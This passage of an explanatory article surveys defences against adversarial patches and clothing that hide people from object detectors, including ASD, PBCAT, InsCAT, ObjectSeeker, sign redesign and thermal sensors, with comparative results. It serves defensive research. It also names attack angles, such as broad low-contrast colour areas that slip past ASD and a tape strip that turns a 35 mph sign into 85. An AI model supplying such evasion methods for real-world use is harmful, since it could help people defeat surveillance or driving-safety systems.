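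Three levels are enough to catch both coarse and fine patterns, but blurring coarse patterns can also erase a small, distant person. ASD therefore runs the detector on four versions of the image, from unblurred to processed at all three levels, and merges the boxes.

Zhang and colleagues tested ASD with three adaptive attacks. One followed the gradient through both ASD and the detector, and another added a contrast penalty to the loss. The third restricted the patch to brightness values between 0.415 and 0.585, a range too narrow to exceed the threshold. The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP against the 2019 type of patch. AP was 37.0% without any defence and 55.5% with adversarial training alone.

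| Adaptive attack | ASD alone | ASD with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through ASD | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| Penalty on contrast | 71.9% | 88.0% |
| Narrow brightness range | 58.8% | 92.7% |

The patch limited to a narrow range got past ASD when ASD was the only defense, because an ordinary detector also responds to low-contrast patterns. When ASD was combined with an adversarially trained detector, the same limit made the patch the weakest of the three. An attacker must then choose between strong patterns, which ASD blurs, and faint ones, which the detector has been trained to resist.

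Zhang and colleagues' argument for the combination has a gap. They prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the contrast of the change at level i is at most 2ⁱε. They then conclude that a pattern with little contrast must be a small change of the kind used in adversarial training, but that is the converse of what they proved and does not follow from it. A flat grey square on a black coat greatly changes every pixel it covers but has contrast only at its edges. An attacker could therefore try broad areas of colour, which ASD measures poorly.

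The results partly fit this concern. With ASD and adversarial training, AP was 70.1% against AdvTexture but 54.6% against AdvCaT's camouflage of broad areas in a few colours. ASD also lost its main advantage against AdvCaT on YOLOv8, where the older LGS scored 60.4% and ASD 53.1%.

In filmed tests, the combination reached an AP of 100% against both kinds of clothes. But the tests used existing videos of clothes made to fool the undefended detector, and adversarial training alone reached at least 99% on them. Such a result guarantees little, since the adversarially trained detector in the clothing study resisted one set of clothes and failed against the next. Running the detector on four versions of each image also increases the processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds.

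### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. At each step, an attack alters the training images to raise the loss, and the training program then adjusts the weights w to lower it:

minimise over w: E [ max over δ in Δ of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_w is the detector, x is an image, y is its correct boxes and labels, and Δ is again the set of allowed changes. If a change in Δ can reverse a cue, relying on that cue no longer lowers the loss, so the detector has to rely on other cues. The method assumes that Δ resembles the changes later attackers will make.

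The adversarial training in the clothing study used only small changes to every pixel. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, found that training on visible patches alone gave poor protection against adversarial clothes, and that doubling the size of the patches greatly reduced robustness. They suspect that a patch large enough to imitate a garment hides so much of the object that the detector has little left to learn from.

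The PBCAT method combines a small visible patch with faint changes to the whole image. It puts a patch in each object's box, with the patch's side proportional to the box's diagonal. The patch's position in the box is random because the detector would learn to locate the box from a patch that was always in the same part of it.

The program then divides the patch into 64 squares and calculates how strongly the loss responds to each one. It keeps the 32 squares with the strongest response and leaves the object visible in the rest. The faint changes cover the whole image but alter each pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack reuses gradients that training has to calculate anyway, so PBCAT takes about as long as ordinary training.

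The table compares AP for Faster R-CNN under adaptive attacks. The PBCAT figures for ordinary photographs and the 2019 patch come from *PBCAT*, Papernotes' summary of the paper. The other rows come from tests by Zhang and colleagues.

| Training or defence | No attack | 2019 patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.2% | 37.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ASD alone | 96.3% | 58.8% | 15.9% | 4.7% |
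| Training on faint changes | 96.0% | 55.5% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| ASD, training on faint changes | 96.1% | 88.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT did about as well against AdvCaT as the combination with ASD, and about ten points worse against the other two. Unlike ASD, it needs no extra processing when the detector runs. Its training included no clothes, so its 60.2% AP against AdvTexture shows that the protection extends to larger patterns. According to Papernotes, AP against AdvTexture was 1.6% after training on patches alone and 24.9% once faint changes were added. Choosing the most sensitive squares accounts for the rest of the gain.

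Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 0.8 points, but these were the INRIA images of pedestrians, which are so easy that even a noticeably weaker detector would do well. Other results suggest that adversarial training can reduce accuracy much more. When Zhang and colleagues trained YOLOv8 with the recipe for faint changes, it lost so much accuracy that they replaced part of the network. Even then, AP on the unattacked INRIA images was 66.3%.

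Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-authored PBCAT, ASD and the clothing study, as well as the attacks AdvTexture and AdvCaT, so the attacks in these tests are probably well implemented. But no other group has yet searched for weaknesses in these results, and a stronger adaptive attack than those tried could lower a defence's AP further.

### When the texture becomes a sign of a person

Adversarial training can also produce a detector that finds people in adversarial clothes by detecting the texture rather than the person. *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, July 2026) explains that adversarial textures appear repeatedly during training on people labeled "person", so the detector can lower its loss by learning to treat the texture itself as a sign that a person is there.

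An invented training set shows the mechanism. It has 1,000 photographs with a person, 500 of whom wear an adversarial texture, and 1,000 photographs of empty scenes. The texture never appears without a person, so it predicts the label perfectly whenever it is present. A detector trained on this set might end up with the score

s = 4a + 6b − 2

where a measures how clearly a head and shoulders are visible, b measures how much of the texture is present, and the detector reports a person if s is above 0.

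| Scene | a | b | Score | Person reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in ordinary clothes | 1 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Person wearing the texture | 1 | 1 | 8 | Yes |
| Empty scene | 0 | 0 | −2 | No |
| Texture hanging on a fence | 0 | 1 | 4 | Yes |

The detector gets the first three scenes right, which are the only ones in its training set. It is more confident about the texture than about the head and shoulders, although it would seem to have overcome the attack in a test on people wearing adversarial clothes.

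This training replaces one proxy with another. The texture used to count as evidence against a person and now counts as evidence for one, so the detector's answer still depends on the cloth. Someone who wanted to hide would have to find a new texture, but anyone could now make the detector report a person who isn't there by hanging up the old one.

Huang and colleagues also found that the shortcut weakens protection against other attacks, as one would expect if the detector has learned to recognise certain textures instead of learning to find people despite them. The usual measure, AP on attacked people, doesn't reveal the problem because it goes up when the texture raises their scores. To detect the shortcut, researchers have to show the detector the texture with nobody in it.

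A detector trained with a method called AT-Mix had a false positive rate of 46.9% on adversarial textures with no person present. Huang and colleagues propose a different method, InsCAT, which reduced the rate to 7.3%. InsCAT compares three kinds of example: a person wearing an adversarial texture, the same person without it, and the texture without a person. Training makes the detector's internal features for the first two more similar to each other and less similar to those for the texture alone. The method also keeps generating attacks against the detector as it changes.

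In the invented training set, the same idea would mean adding the texture to 500 of the 1,000 empty scenes. Half of the scenes with the texture would then contain a person, and so would half of those without it. The texture would no longer help predict the label, so the detector would have to use the head and shoulders.

Huang and colleagues tested InsCAT on eight separately generated textures and three families of detectors. On people rendered into scenes from nuScenes, a driving dataset, InsCAT averaged 82.3% AP under attack, 11.1 points above the strongest competing method. So removing the shortcut did not make the detector worse at finding people in adversarial clothes. In tests with printed garments, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.6%, and the false positive rate was 1.8%.

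At a rate of 7.3%, the detector still reports a false person in about one of every 14 cases, so the texture still has some influence. The average over eight textures measures how well the training carries over to patterns made separately from it, but an attacker who optimised a new texture against the finished detector might fool it more often. The training removes only the link it has examples of, so the detector may have learned some other regularity in the attacked images.

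PBCAT also puts its visible patches only inside the boxes of real objects, so a detector trained with it might learn a similar shortcut. The risk may be smaller because the patches keep changing and appear on many kinds of object. Testing the trained detector on patches in empty scenes would show whether it had learned the shortcut.

### What masking can guarantee

A better attack might still defeat any of these defences. A certified defence proves that no pattern of a given kind can succeed on a particular image. ObjectSeeker, which Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues published in 2023, does this for patches meant to hide objects from a detector.

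ObjectSeeker draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, each with a different side blanked out. If a patch lies entirely on one side of a line, one of these copies contains none of it. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on the original and all the copies, then merges the boxes.

Suppose that a person has a small patch on the chest. A horizontal line just above the patch gives a copy with only the head and shoulders. If the detector finds the person in that copy, the attacker can't prevent it by changing the pattern, because no pixel of the patch is in the copy. To certify the person, the program checks every position that the patch could have:

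for every position p, there is a copy without p in which the detector finds the person

The proof covers every pattern, including any that an adaptive attack produces. It does not require finding the patch, and it works with an ordinary detector as long as the detector can recognise a person from a partial view.

The guarantee has other limits. It applies to one object in one image and assumes a maximum size and number of patches. It ensures that the merged results include a box on the object, but a box drawn around a head and shoulders may fit the whole person poorly. It doesn't rule out false boxes, so it gives no protection against an appearing attack. It also doesn't cover clothes, because removing the shirt and trousers from a copy of the image removes most of the person too.

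In the 2025 benchmark, ObjectSeeker raised YOLOv3's AP from 32.2% to 69.2% against a single patch, while PAD, NAPGuard and NutNet all reached about 87%. But the benchmark tested only one known attack, with no adaptive version, which favours defences without a guarantee. Zheng and colleagues also point out that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches it has to allow for.

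In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues put an adversarial texture over the whole scene, an attack that ObjectSeeker's guarantee doesn't cover. In simulation, recall for people on a small version of YOLOv5 fell by 43 points without ObjectSeeker and by 35 points with it. This doesn't contradict the proof, because blanking out one side of the scene still leaves the texture on the other.

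### Redesigning the signs or adding a sensor

Researchers have proposed redesigning traffic signs so that models are less likely to confuse them. This remedy is possible for signs, but not for people or aircraft, because a public authority decides what signs look like. The search for a design can use the same formula as adversarial training, except that it adjusts the sign's symbols and colours along with the model's weights.

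In the example with 400 weak cues, the rule that used only the stable cue missed 15.9% of objects. If a new design raised that cue's average from 1 to 3, the same rule would miss only 0.13%. Using all 401 cues missed 1.3%, so there would be no reason to use the weak ones. A clearer sign could avoid the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

A new sign design might help against attacks like the strip of tape that made a 35 mph sign read as 85 mph. The digits 3 and 8 differ by a few short strokes, so a small change turns one into the other. If each speed limit also had its own colour or border, an attacker would have to change much more of the sign. But the new design would have to remain clear to drivers, and countries would have to replace their existing signs. It would also do little to stop someone from hiding a sign completely.

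A printed colour pattern that fools a visible-light detector may not affect a second sensor. A thermal camera, for example, records heat, so ordinary ink may hardly show up in its image. How much this helps depends on how the system combines the two results. Suppose a pattern hides a person from the visible-light detector in 90% of frames, and the thermal detector independently misses the person in 5%. If either detection is enough to report a person, the system misses the person in 4.5% of frames. If both detectors have to agree, it misses the person in 90.5%, which is slightly worse than the visible-light detector alone. However, accepting either detection also means that a false person in either image is enough to fool the system.

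The 4.5% figure also depends on the attacker ignoring the thermal camera. A garment can change how much heat reaches that camera as well as which colours are visible, so an attacker can optimise it against both detectors at once. In 2026, researchers presented clothing that evaded paired visible and thermal detectors.
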